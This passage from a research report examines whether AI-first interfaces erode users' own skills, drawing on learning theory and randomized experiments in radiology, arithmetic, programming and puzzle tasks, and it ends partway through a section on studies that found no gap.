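# Does AI-first interface design erode users' skills over time?

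## What AI-first design is and how skill loss is measured

AI-first design shows users the machine's suggestion before they have formed an answer, or as soon as they start the task. Phone keyboards, navigation apps and many of the programs that help doctors read medical images work this way. The main alternative is human-first design, which requires the person's own attempt before showing the AI's. AI-first design can save time and improve the work at hand. Whether it also makes people worse at that work once the AI is off is a separate question. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Scientific American, June 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

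### One X-ray, four interfaces

A radiologist might read an X-ray with a program that estimates how likely each of several dozen abnormalities is. An AI-first interface shows the estimates beside the image as soon as it opens. A human-first interface shows them only after she has entered her own diagnosis, which she can then revise. An on-demand interface shows them only if she presses a button. With no AI, she sees only the image.

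Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, built AI-first and human-first versions of an interface for 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs and checked each one for 33 possible findings. A red triangle marked every finding the AI reported with at least 60% confidence. One group saw the triangles from the start. The other group made provisional diagnoses, then clicked a button to see what the AI had flagged. Both groups had the same images and the same AI, so any difference in their answers came from when they saw the AI's findings or, with so few people, from chance.

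Terms for the two orders vary by field. Fogliato and colleagues call them "one-step" and "two-step". *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses "AI-first" and "human-first", and also describes a version that makes people wait 30 seconds before the AI's decision appears. Waiting and answering first are both forms of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they can accept a suggestion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) for makers of radiology computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected abnormalities on medical images. The guidance calls a device "concurrent" if it can show its marks at any time during the reading, and a "second reader" if it shows them only after the clinician has finished an ordinary interpretation. The same detection program could therefore be AI-first or human-first, depending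 on the hospital.

Researchers have mostly studied the AI-first order. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles published between 2013 and June 2023, counted 131 sequences of interaction between people and decision aids. The AI's answer came with the problem in 67 of them and followed the person's own prediction in 28. Users had to request something from the AI in 25, but that count overstates how common on-demand help was, because users requested the AI's solution in only 14 sequences and could do without it in only three of those.

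Autocomplete is AI-first because it proposes words after a few keystrokes, and the writer either accepts them or types past them. Route guidance is also AI-first, since it announces a turn before the driver has considered one. So is computer-aided detection (CADe) for colonoscopy, which marks suspected polyps on the live picture, though an alert doctor will sometimes spot a polyp before the mark appears. A coding assistant that completes a line as the programmer types is AI-first, while one in a help panel at the side of the screen is on-demand.

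Chatbots don't belong to a single category, because people can use them before or after attempting a task themselves. In its March report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, sorts conversations into five modes: directive, feedback loop, task iteration, validation and learning. People who hand over a whole task in a directive request see the AI's answer first, while those who bring finished work for validation have already made an attempt. Use also varies by product. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that the median chat conversation producing a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session doing the same in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt.

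People can work in a human-first order even when the design isn't human-first. A student may draft an essay and then ask a chatbot for criticism, but the interface doesn't require this, and tomorrow she may paste in the question instead. An experiment that only gives people a chatbot will therefore measure whatever mix of human-first and AI-first use they choose.

### Two senses of "deskilling"

Economists and sociologists used the word "deskilling" long before anyone applied it to AI interfaces. In their sense, a job is deskilled when a new machine or a new division of labour lets less skilled workers do what once took a craftsman. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* made the idea widely known in 1974.

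The older sense is still in use. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) estimated how many years of schooling different work tasks require. The average was 13.2 years across the US economy and 14.4 years for the tasks that people brought to Claude. If workers stopped doing the tasks that AI covers, their remaining work would on average require less education. Travel agents, for example, would stop planning itineraries but still print tickets and collect payments. Property managers' remaining work would instead require more education, because they would stop doing bookkeeping but still handle negotiations.

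Those figures describe a travel agent's job that has lost some of its tasks. They don't measure the agent's ability, and the agent might still plan a fine itinerary if a customer asked for one. In the psychological sense, deskilling is a fall in the unassisted performance of someone who already had the skill. Either kind of deskilling can occur without the other. For example, an endoscopist's unaided eye can grow less sharp while the job demands as much skill as ever. From here on, this report uses "deskilling" only in the psychological sense.

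### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose people do badly when their AI is switched off. At least four different things could have happened.

Users may have lost a skill they once had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. Scientific American describes accountants who had used an automated (non-AI) accounting system continuously for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

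People may also lack a skill because they never fully learned it. Failure to learn means that a learner gains less skill with AI than she would have gained without it, and medical writers often call it "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing that term alongside "deskilling" and "mis-skilling", which means picking up faulty reasoning from the AI's errors. *AI In Dental Education* describes never-skilling as the risk for trainees and deskilling as the risk for experienced clinicians. That is a useful rule of thumb, but experienced people also keep learning, and a specialist can fail to learn a new technique just as a student can. Mis-skilling can happen at any career stage and also lowers the unassisted score, so to detect it, a researcher has to look at which mistakes people make as well as how many.

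A third possibility is that people keep the skill but put in less effort. A person who has spent half an hour getting instant answers may find the next problem tedious without them and give up early. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 191 of 354 participants worked through 12 fraction problems with a sidebar AI that already had every solution. The experimenters then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. A low score on those three could reflect weaker arithmetic, annoyance, or both.

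The last outcome is dependence on the tool, meaning that the person does better with it than without it. Most useful tools, including spectacles, create this kind of dependence, and it requires no change in the person. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that people working with AI can perform at a high level because they are "borrowing skills from the AI". Without the AI, their performance drops to the level of their own skill. That drop can be dangerous if the system fails at a bad moment, but it is not evidence that their skill has declined.

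### A worked example

Suppose an experienced user scores 70 on a test without AI. After working with an AI for some months, she scores 85 with it and 66 without it. A similar person who worked without AI over the same period, the control, goes from 70 to 74. Suppose also that a learner goes from 40 to 55 after training with AI, while a control learner goes from 40 to 60.

| Person | Unassisted score before | Unassisted score after | Own change | Difference from control |
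|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, used AI | 70 | 66 | −4 | −8 |
| Experienced, control | 70 | 74 | +4 | |
| Learner, used AI | 40 | 55 | +15 | −5 |
| Learner, control | 40 | 60 | +20 | |

Skill loss is measured by comparing unassisted scores. The user's score fell by 4 points while the control's rose by 4, so her loss relative to the control is 8 points. The 19-point drop she would notice on the day, from 85 with the AI to 66 without it, does not measure skill loss because it includes the AI's contribution. Had her skill stayed at exactly 70, her score would still have fallen by 15 points when the AI was turned off.

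How to interpret the 8-point difference depends on why the control improved. If the second test was slightly easier, or people do better on any test the second time, the experienced user had the same advantage and her score still fell, so her underlying skill dropped by the full 8 points. If the control improved through months of real practice, the user lost 4 points of existing skill and failed to gain another 4. The comparison shows an 8-point difference in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

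The learner's case is easier to overlook. She improved by 15 points and will probably feel that the AI taught her a lot, but she would have scored 5 points higher with ordinary training. That shortfall is failure to learn, and her own record would not reveal it.

One person's score can vary by several points from day to day, so in practice these calculations are only useful for group averages. To compare studies that use different tests, researchers divide the difference between group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the SD is 16 points, meaning roughly two-thirds of people score within 16 points of the average, then an 8-point loss is an effect of 0.5 SD. The average AI user would then score about as well as the control participant who ranks 31st from the bottom out of 100. The same loss would be an effect of 1 SD among specialists whose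 scores vary less, with an SD of 8 points.

### What a sound test needs

The example relies on a baseline, a comparison group and a test with the AI removed. A sound test also needs a delay before the final measurement. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, ran an experiment with all of these except the delay. Their 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then in one of three groups of conditions for 20 minutes, then alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no AI. Participants in the other two could click for AI help that revealed the correct place of one object, which deducted fewer points in one group than in the other.

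All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly. The group without AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute between the first and last phases, the high-cost group 1.66 and the low-cost group 1.32. On average, no group lost skill, but the figures suggest that people with AI help learned less. The evidence is weak, because if low-cost help made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the low-cost and no-AI groups nearly one time in ten. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the gap, since all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly in the last phase. The difference was in speed, with the low-cost group taking 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-AI group 92.

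Without a baseline, a low final score could mean that people lost a skill or that they never had it, and no later analysis can tell which. Random assignment solves part of this problem because it makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end can be attributed to the AI. But it can't show whether the AI group got worse or just improved less. The fraction experiment began with the AI already in place, so its final three problems compare the two groups without showing whether either had declined. Measuring skill loss also requires the task to stay the same. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) argues that precision medicine keeps redrawing the categories of disease, so a doctor may keep a skill that no longer fits the work.

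Without a comparison group, the experienced user's loss looks like 4 points when it is 8, and the learner looks like a success. The result can also reflect other changes over the same months, such as harder cases or a heavier workload. This is a concern for the widely reported colonoscopy figures from Poland, which compare one three-month period with another. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy than comparisons between groups that participants sorted themselves into. In the puzzle experiment, participants who chose to ask for help scored lower afterwards than those who didn't, 3.42 correct objects per minute against 3.86, but people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask.

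If the AI is available during the test, the score measures the person and the AI together. Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle phase to predict final unassisted performance, and for people who had used the AI, the predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 objects per minute. Removing the AI solves this problem only if the unassisted task resembles the assisted one, since otherwise a poor result may only mean that the tasks differed. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) requires the two tasks to be similar and the assisted task to come first.

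The requirement experimenters most often skip is a delay before the unassisted test, because bringing people back is expensive. The puzzle experiment took a median of 56 minutes from start to finish. A test given minutes after the AI is removed can underestimate lasting skill, because people are most irritated then, or overestimate it, because they still remember things they will forget within days. Other measures can partly substitute for a delay. Wu and colleagues raised the bonus for correct answers from 15 to 18 cents in the final phase, which gave people some reason to keep trying. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on fraction arithmetic, asked participants how much mental effort they had put into the unassisted test.

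A delay between tests also makes people less likely to remember particular cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions when clinicians read the same images more than once. Its example designs compare clinicians with and without the device, which shows whether the device helps. To find out whether the clinicians' own skill has changed, a researcher would have to repeat the unaided reading after months of use and have a group that never had the device do the same. The researcher would also have to monitor the waiting period, since people may practise during it or keep using AI elsewhere.

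## Why practice with an AI might weaken or build skill

Some theories of learning predict that help from an AI will weaken a person's own skill, because people learn by working for an answer and keep a skill by using it. Others predict that it will build skill, because people also learn from good examples and quick correction. Most of these theories are older than chatbots, and their evidence comes from control rooms, classrooms and psychology laboratories.

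### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, sets out much of the argument that automation can weaken skill. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft that a machine controls while a person stands by to take over. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. That skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent long enough watching the machine "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

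Mental skills also depend on practice. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they come to understand an industrial plant by trying things and seeing what happens. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, so they risked deskilling, or losing skills they already had. Bainbridge reported a concern that these supervisors were relying on skills that later generations would have no chance to acquire.

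Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is mostly about machines that act on their own, but a short passage discusses computer advice, which is closer to AI-first design. Bainbridge argued that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent". Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was out of the question. These arguments were based on what psychologists then knew about skill, and Bainbridge did not measure whether operators' skills declined.

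### How fast unused skills fade

Other psychologists have measured decline many times, usually by training people, leaving them without practice and testing them again. In 1998 Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 such results. They found a loss of 0.01 SD within a day and 1.40 SD after a year or more, as Tatel (2023) reports in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. Performance declined more on mental tasks (1.15 SD) than on physical ones (0.75 SD). The one-year figure is unreliable because only about four of the 189 results came from gaps of more than a year, while half came from gaps of a week or less.

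A newer analysis of 1,344 results, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), shows a somewhat slower decline. Accuracy fell by 0.08 SD per month without practice, or about 1 SD over a year, and people lost half of their training gains after about six and a half months. It covers only skills that involve movement, so it may not apply to reading an X-ray. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pools 111 results from training relevant to workplaces. The average loss was 0.38 SD, with no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the size of the loss. Skills clearly fade without use, but no single rate applies to all of them.

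These figures also describe people who have stopped practising. A radiologist with an AI-first interface still looks at X-rays all day and presumably still thinks about some of them. Her skill should therefore fade more slowly than if she had left the job, and the more of the thinking she still does, the slower it should fade.

Unused skills are also easier to regain than to learn from scratch. Tatel describes an early researcher, Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Swift and others who ran similar experiments on themselves took less time to relearn a skill than to learn it. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, explain that memories remain after long disuse but become hard to retrieve. If they are right, a deskilled expert should recover after a little unaided practice, whereas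 someone who never learned the skill has nothing to recover. Researchers could therefore use the speed of recovery to tell deskilling from failure to learn.

### Handing over the effort

An expert could lose a skill through disuse. People with a tool at hand stop using a skill because they hand part of the mental task to the tool to reduce effort, which is called cognitive offloading. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people remember less of what they study if they can store it on a computer, partly because they put less effort into learning it, and predicts the same effect for skills that people hand over entirely to AI.

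Cash and colleagues also expect the damage to be narrow. Training people on memory or attention tasks mostly improves their performance on those particular tasks, which suggests that the underlying capacities are hard to change. A radiologist who relies on AI might therefore get worse at reading X-rays without becoming less attentive in general. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could do more damage.

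Research on "desirable difficulties", conditions that make practice slower and harder but improve what people retain, gives a more specific reason to worry about AI-first design. One such difficulty is having to produce an answer, which an AI-first interface makes unnecessary. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes the "generation effect", the long-term advantage of producing an answer over being shown it.

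Their explanation separates two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something now, and storage strength is how firmly it is connected to everything else she knows. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength. Recalling something adds most to storage strength when it is hard to do, and little when the answer is fresh in mind. Easy practice can therefore produce excellent scores that day and poor ones later.

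In one experiment on the order of practice that Bjork and Bjork describe, people learned three movement sequences, either one at a time or in random order. Those who practised one at a time improved faster. But when the experimenters tested everyone in random order ten days later, that group seemed to have learned almost nothing, and the random-order group did far better. The experiment didn't involve AI, so it supports the general theory but leaves open how far the theory applies to AI help.

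Bjork and Bjork stress that difficulty helps only learners with enough background knowledge to respond to it. People sometimes learn more from studying an answer after first guessing wrong, but the guess has to draw on relevant knowledge. A student who knows no anatomy will gain little from staring at an X-ray before she sees the diagnosis.

### Why users might not notice

Brooke Macnamara, one of Cash's coauthors, and other researchers argued in a 2024 paper that people may be unaware of this kind of decline. A surgeon who stopped operating for a year would know she was out of practice. But if she operates every week with an AI suggesting the next step, she keeps succeeding and never has to find out how she would manage alone. Trainees can likewise misjudge their own skill when their scores rise with an AI's help.

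Bjork and Bjork report evidence that smooth practice can mislead people about how well they have learned a skill. People who had learned keystroke patterns one at a time were markedly overconfident about how well they would do the next day, while those who had practised them in mixed order predicted their scores quite closely. Many people in the survey reported by Scientific American feared losing skills, but that doesn't mean they could detect a decline in themselves. If Macnamara is right, asking people whether their skills have slipped is a poor way to find out, and people won't seek practice they don't think they need.

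### How help could build skill

The argument that practice with an AI might build skill starts with worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out. Beginners who tackle a problem unaided often spend so much attention on trial and error that they have little left for noticing which method suits which problem. A worked example shows them the method directly. In some experiments with tutoring software, students who studied examples learned about as much as those who only solved problems, in less time. Examples should teach experts less because they already know the method, but researchers have not always found that beginners benefit more.

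An AI's output is a worked example only if it shows the steps. A chatbot's line-by-line solution to an equation qualifies, but a red triangle on an X-ray gives only the answer. The steps also have to be correct, and the user has to study them. Cash and colleagues mention preliminary evidence, including experiments with cover letters, that people can perform better later if they treat an AI's output as an example to emulate.

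Practice with an AI might also build skill through faster feedback. A radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether her diagnosis was right, or never find out, while an AI can respond in seconds. But she has to make her own diagnosis before the AI can respond to it, which favours human-first design. The AI's response is also only a second opinion, and it may be wrong.

Most experiments on people working with AI have given participants little chance to learn from feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies. Only 10 told participants the correct answers in any condition, and the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations (SD) below the better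 of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 SD above it, though that estimate is also compatible with no advantage. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, and the scores measure how well the person and AI perform together, so they are only limited, indirect evidence about unassisted skill.

An AI can also free attention for harder work. A programmer who lets an assistant write routine code can spend the time saved on the program's design and get better at design. But she has to use the time that way, and she may need the routine work more than she thinks. Bainbridge observed that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over. Someone who steps in only for the difficult moments doesn't get that preparation.

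### The assistance dilemma

Koedinger and Aleven studied tutoring software that offers feedback and hints, and they called the question of when a tutor should give or withhold help the "assistance dilemma". Learners who get too much help have nothing left to work out, while those who get too little are stuck.

LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a wiki entry from a learning-research centre, describes the question as central to a long dispute between supporters of direct instruction and of discovery. It proposes measuring how the best level of help changes with the goal and with what the student already knows. That is sensible, but until someone has done this, "it depends on the learner" fits almost any result, so a useful prediction has to specify who will gain and when.

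### An illustration with made-up numbers

The main ideas can combine into a simple sum, in which the change in skill equals learning from effort, plus learning from examples, minus forgetting. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. "With AI" means AI-first design, and everyone practises for the same length of time.

| Person | Effort | Examples | Forgetting | Change in skill |
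|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, no AI | 6 | 0 | −1 | +5 |
| Novice, with AI | 3 | 5 | −1 | +7 |
| Expert, no AI | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Expert, with AI | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |

The AI halves what the novice learns from effort, but the novice learns more than enough from its examples to make up for the loss. The expert has nothing to learn from the examples, and with AI her daily work no longer replaces what she forgets, so she slowly gets worse.

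Because people forget the same amount with or without AI, practice with an AI builds more skill than practice alone only if they learn more from its examples than they lose by making less effort. The novice gains 5 from the examples and loses 3 from making less effort. If she copied the answers without reading them and learned only 1 from the examples, her skill would rise by 3 (3 from her own effort, plus 1 from the examples, minus 1 for forgetting). This is failure to learn, because she would have gained 5 alone.

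With human-first design, users still make the effort and see the examples afterwards. At the same pace, the novice would gain 6 + 5 − 1 = 10 and the expert's skill would not change (2 + 0 − 2 = 0). But attempting every problem first takes time. If the novice got through only half as many problems, she would gain 3 + 2.5 − 1 = 4.5, which is less than the 7 she gains with AI-first design. So whether human-first design teaches more may depend on whether researchers hold constant the time or the number of problems.

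A delay can also change the ranking, making the AI look helpful on the day but slightly harmful a month later. Suppose half of the learning from examples is lost after a month and all of the learning from effort remains. The AI-first novice then keeps 3 + 2.5 − 1 = 4.5, against 5 for the novice who worked alone.

### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Novices and experts | Immediate and delayed tests | AI-first and human-first design |
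|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Experts lose most, because they have most to lose | Almost no loss within a day, more over months | Human-first protects skill if the attempts are genuine |
| Cognitive offloading | Both suffer, but only in the part they hand over | Poorer learning shows at once and persists | Human-first does better |
| Desirable difficulties | Anyone able to attempt the task suffers from skipping it | AI users look fine at first and worse later | Human-first does better unless the task is too hard |
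| Worked examples | Novices gain, experts gain little | Gains show at once | AI-first suits novices and saves time |
| Faster feedback | Both gain where feedback is normally slow | Gains build up over many cases | Human-first does better |
| Freed attention | People who know the routine parts gain | Gains show only in tests of the harder parts | AI-first saves most time |

The theories' predictions differ most for novices whose AI-first help shows its steps. Worked-example theory predicts that they will do well immediately after the AI is removed, and offloading theory predicts the opposite. If they do well at first but badly some weeks later, that favours the theory of desirable difficulties.

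Researchers can learn very little about forgetting in experts from short experiments. At a forgetting rate of 0.08 SD a month, three months of complete disuse would lower experts' scores by only 0.24 SD. An experiment comparing two groups' final scores would need about 270 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, and an hour with an AI should cause no measurable forgetting. If experts' unassisted performance drops sharply within a few weeks, ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation, and researchers should look first at reduced effort or a change in the cases.

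## Experiments that test people right after the AI is removed

One way to look for skill loss is to let some people work with an AI, take it away, and have everyone do the task alone moments later. This can take about an hour, and researchers usually choose at random who gets the AI. Most of the assistants were chatbots or help buttons that people could ignore, so they offered help on demand. But many participants asked for the answer straight away, so they worked as they would in an AI-first design, with the AI's answer coming before their own attempt.

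### The gap after the AI disappears

Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 participants for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Two used fraction arithmetic (the first is described earlier), and one used reading questions. In each experiment, the AI group worked on 5 to 12 problems with the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a solution just by typing "answer?". Everyone then did three more problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

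| Experiment | People analysed | Solve rate, AI group | Solve rate, control | Skip rate, AI group | Skip rate, control | Gap in solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.45 SD |
| Second fraction experiment | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 SD |
| Reading experiment | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.42 SD |

The first fraction experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To include only people who could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Control participants had to solve these themselves while AI users could ask the chatbot, so the rule removed the weakest control participants but kept most of the weakest AI users. Together with an attention check, it removed 43 of 163 controls and only 6 of 191 AI users.

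This could account for the whole gap. If everyone who was dropped would have solved none of the final three problems, putting them back would bring both groups to an average of about 0.55. That is the extreme case, but people who had solved fewer than 3 of 12 problems would probably not have done much better on the last three.

In the second fraction experiment, the researchers gave participants three easy problems before anyone saw the AI, then excluded the 41 people in each group who got none right or failed an attention check. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen, and removed it before the final problems so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. If the AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 50. Among people who had solved all three easy problems,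 the gap was 7 points.

This is the most trustworthy of the three estimates, though it may still be a little high. The instructions urged controls to use pen and paper and take their time, but gave AI users no such advice. Controls who had worked the first 11 problems on paper presumably still had it at hand for the last three.

The difference in skipping was only 3 points in the second fraction experiment, and chance would produce one that large about one time in four. Few people skipped anything, so 585 participants were too few to reliably detect an effect of this size (0.10 SD). That would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. Liu and colleagues suggest the result was also weak because the AI group's average combined people who used the chatbot in very different ways.

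The reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The researchers counted any answer within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. They excluded fairly even shares of the two groups, 19 of 104 AI users and 14 of 97 controls. When they also dropped the two lowest-scoring AI users as a precaution, the gap was still 11 points.

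### Learning something new

Adults have practiced fractions and reading since school, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something for the first time. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution. Then everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio without the AI.

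The AI users scored 4.15 points lower on average than the controls, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, which Shen and Tamkin describe as 17%. The AI users weren't reliably faster either, partly because some spent as long as 11 minutes composing questions. Every AI user finished the second task. Four of the 26 controls ran out of time and so covered less of the material, but the controls still scored higher as a group.

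The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but the screen recordings suggest a reason. The median control participant ran into three errors, and the median AI user only one. Controls also hit more errors specific to Trio and had to work out what had gone wrong. This fits the theory of desirable difficulties. Typing the code doesn't seem to have taught anything, since people who copied the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

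Coding agents edit a user's files directly, which leaves the user less to do than a chat assistant does. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a related idea with 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory, and then had 20 minutes to add features to it with only the limited chatbot.

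Agent users built the page faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 SD lower on questions about it. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced first versions as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but understood them less well.

The agent users did no worse at adding features, probably because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the agent users did worse. But that adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because a student who wrote an excellent first version with only the limited chatbot is probably a stronger programmer than one who got an equally good version from an agent.

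This experiment also measured how well students understood one particular program, which is narrower than skill. A manager who has a colleague draft a report will know less about it, but she doesn't become a worse writer. Not understanding the program is still a problem for anyone who has to check the code. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old when the paper appeared in July 2026, and the students prompted it about six times on average. Users would presumably understand even less if an agent did the whole job from one instruction.

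### Who asks for the answer

Researchers usually assign access to the AI at random and then let people choose how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) uses this distinction to sort the experiments. Comparisons between types of use are therefore comparisons between groups that people sorted themselves into, which is easy to forget because the differences between these groups are often much larger than the main result. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of their AI users into six patterns.

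| What the programmer did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
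| Had it repeatedly check or fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These results don't show that anyone can use an AI safely by asking for explanations, because the programmers chose these patterns themselves and each group is tiny. The four who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored the lowest, as one would expect of people who were already struggling.

The second fraction experiment suggests that this kind of self-selection matters. Of the people with the chatbot, 61% said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls' 77%. The 37 who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, 12 percentage points more than the controls, who had also worked without help. Chance may explain some of that difference, but people who ignore a chatbot that would give them answers are probably also more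 motivated or better at fractions. If so, the people who asked for answers were less motivated or less able to begin with, and part of their low score was not due to the AI. The groups had similar scores on three easy problems beforehand, but those problems are a coarse test of ability and a poor measure of motivation.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with a chatbot and then similar puzzles alone. Those who explained their thinking to the chatbot tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked it for the move tended to do worse (−0.22). But the way people used the chatbot may not have caused the difference, because good players may have more thoughts to explain.

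Matching people on their starting ability removes part of the problem. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, did this with 132 people, using the same kind of six-object logic puzzle as the experiment described earlier that varied the cost of help. The "AI" was a button that revealed correct positions. The researchers paired each person who used it with a non-user who had been about as fast and accurate at the start. Heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, against 4.99 for their matches, and took 116 seconds per puzzle against 78. Light users were no slower than their matches and perhaps slightly more accurate. Heavy users can't have done worse just because they started out worse, but some may have asked for help because they were losing interest or learning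 slowly.

How long people try before asking may matter more than how often they ask. In the experiment on the cost of help, Wu and colleagues estimated each person's skill before and after the middle phase from speed and accuracy together. They then fitted this equation, in which starting skill and time alone are measured from the group average:

Expected gain in skill = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting skill + 0.13 × share of time spent working alone

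The number of requests did not predict accuracy or speed after adjustment for starting skill, but time spent working independently did. Each extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. If the relationship is causal, it would favour human-first design. However, participants chose how long to work on their own, and the plausible range for the 0.13 estimate runs from almost zero to 0.25.

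Better evidence comes from experimentally changing how much people use the AI, which the Irvine researchers did by varying its price. A request cost 0.1 points (1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (2.7 cents) in the other. The low-cost group asked for help about twice as often (6.67 times versus 3.33), though that difference is statistically weak. The low-cost group later worked more slowly than people with no AI, while the high-cost group took 87 seconds per puzzle, about as long as people with no AI.

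Wu, Yao and colleagues found that people who had a button that revealed one position later did worse than people with no AI, while those whose button revealed three positions did about as well as people with no AI. If help replaces thinking, one might expect the three-position button to do more harm. The researchers suspect that a single position interrupts people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. The evidence for harm is weak, as chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 12. In the other Irvine experiment, the button that took more points was also nearly identical to the one-position button, revealing one position for 0.18 points instead of 0.2, yet its users finished as fast as people without AI.

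The three-position button may have helped strong starters and hurt weak ones. Strong starters who had used the button later placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 for strong starters who had no AI. Weak starters placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 without AI. The weak starters used the button more and were more confident that they had found a strategy. Under worked-example theory, the weaker group should have improved, but the button showed positions without reasoning, so there was no method to study. With roughly 20 people in each of these four groups, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

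An experiment can also require the behaviour that seems to protect learning. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) compared two groups of novice programmers who had the same AI and task, but only one group had to explain the AI's code as they built their program. Both groups' programs worked equally well, but the success rate in a later repair task was 38 percentage points higher among those who had explained the code. This is stronger evidence for the value of explanation than the two programmers' 86% score on the Trio quiz.

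### When no gap appears

The experiment closest to AI-first design found no lasting harm. In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had 189 people play a computer game in which they steered a square to catch moving circles worth different numbers of points. For some players, an AI continuously drew a line to the best place to go next, without being asked.

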